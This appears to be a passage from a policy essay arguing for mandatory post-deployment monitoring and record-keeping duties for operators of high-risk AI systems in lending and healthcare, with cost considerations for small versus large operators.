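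The case for stricter duties is that operators pay for monitoring while other people suffer much of the harm. A refused applicant can't see that the model was wrong, and a patient can't know that another hospital would have offered radiotherapy. Under voluntary guidance, an operator can choose a measure that makes its system look good, or decide not to measure at all. Uuk reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act.

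Storing the model version, the output and the action taken is cheap for most systems, whereas the 20 random loans in the earlier example cost the bank about $52,000. Lawmakers could therefore require these records from every operator of a high-risk system, and require random approvals or comparison groups only from large operators whose decisions affect many people. A small hospital might still be unable to detect a rise in risk by itself, but the system's developer could detect it using records from all its customers.
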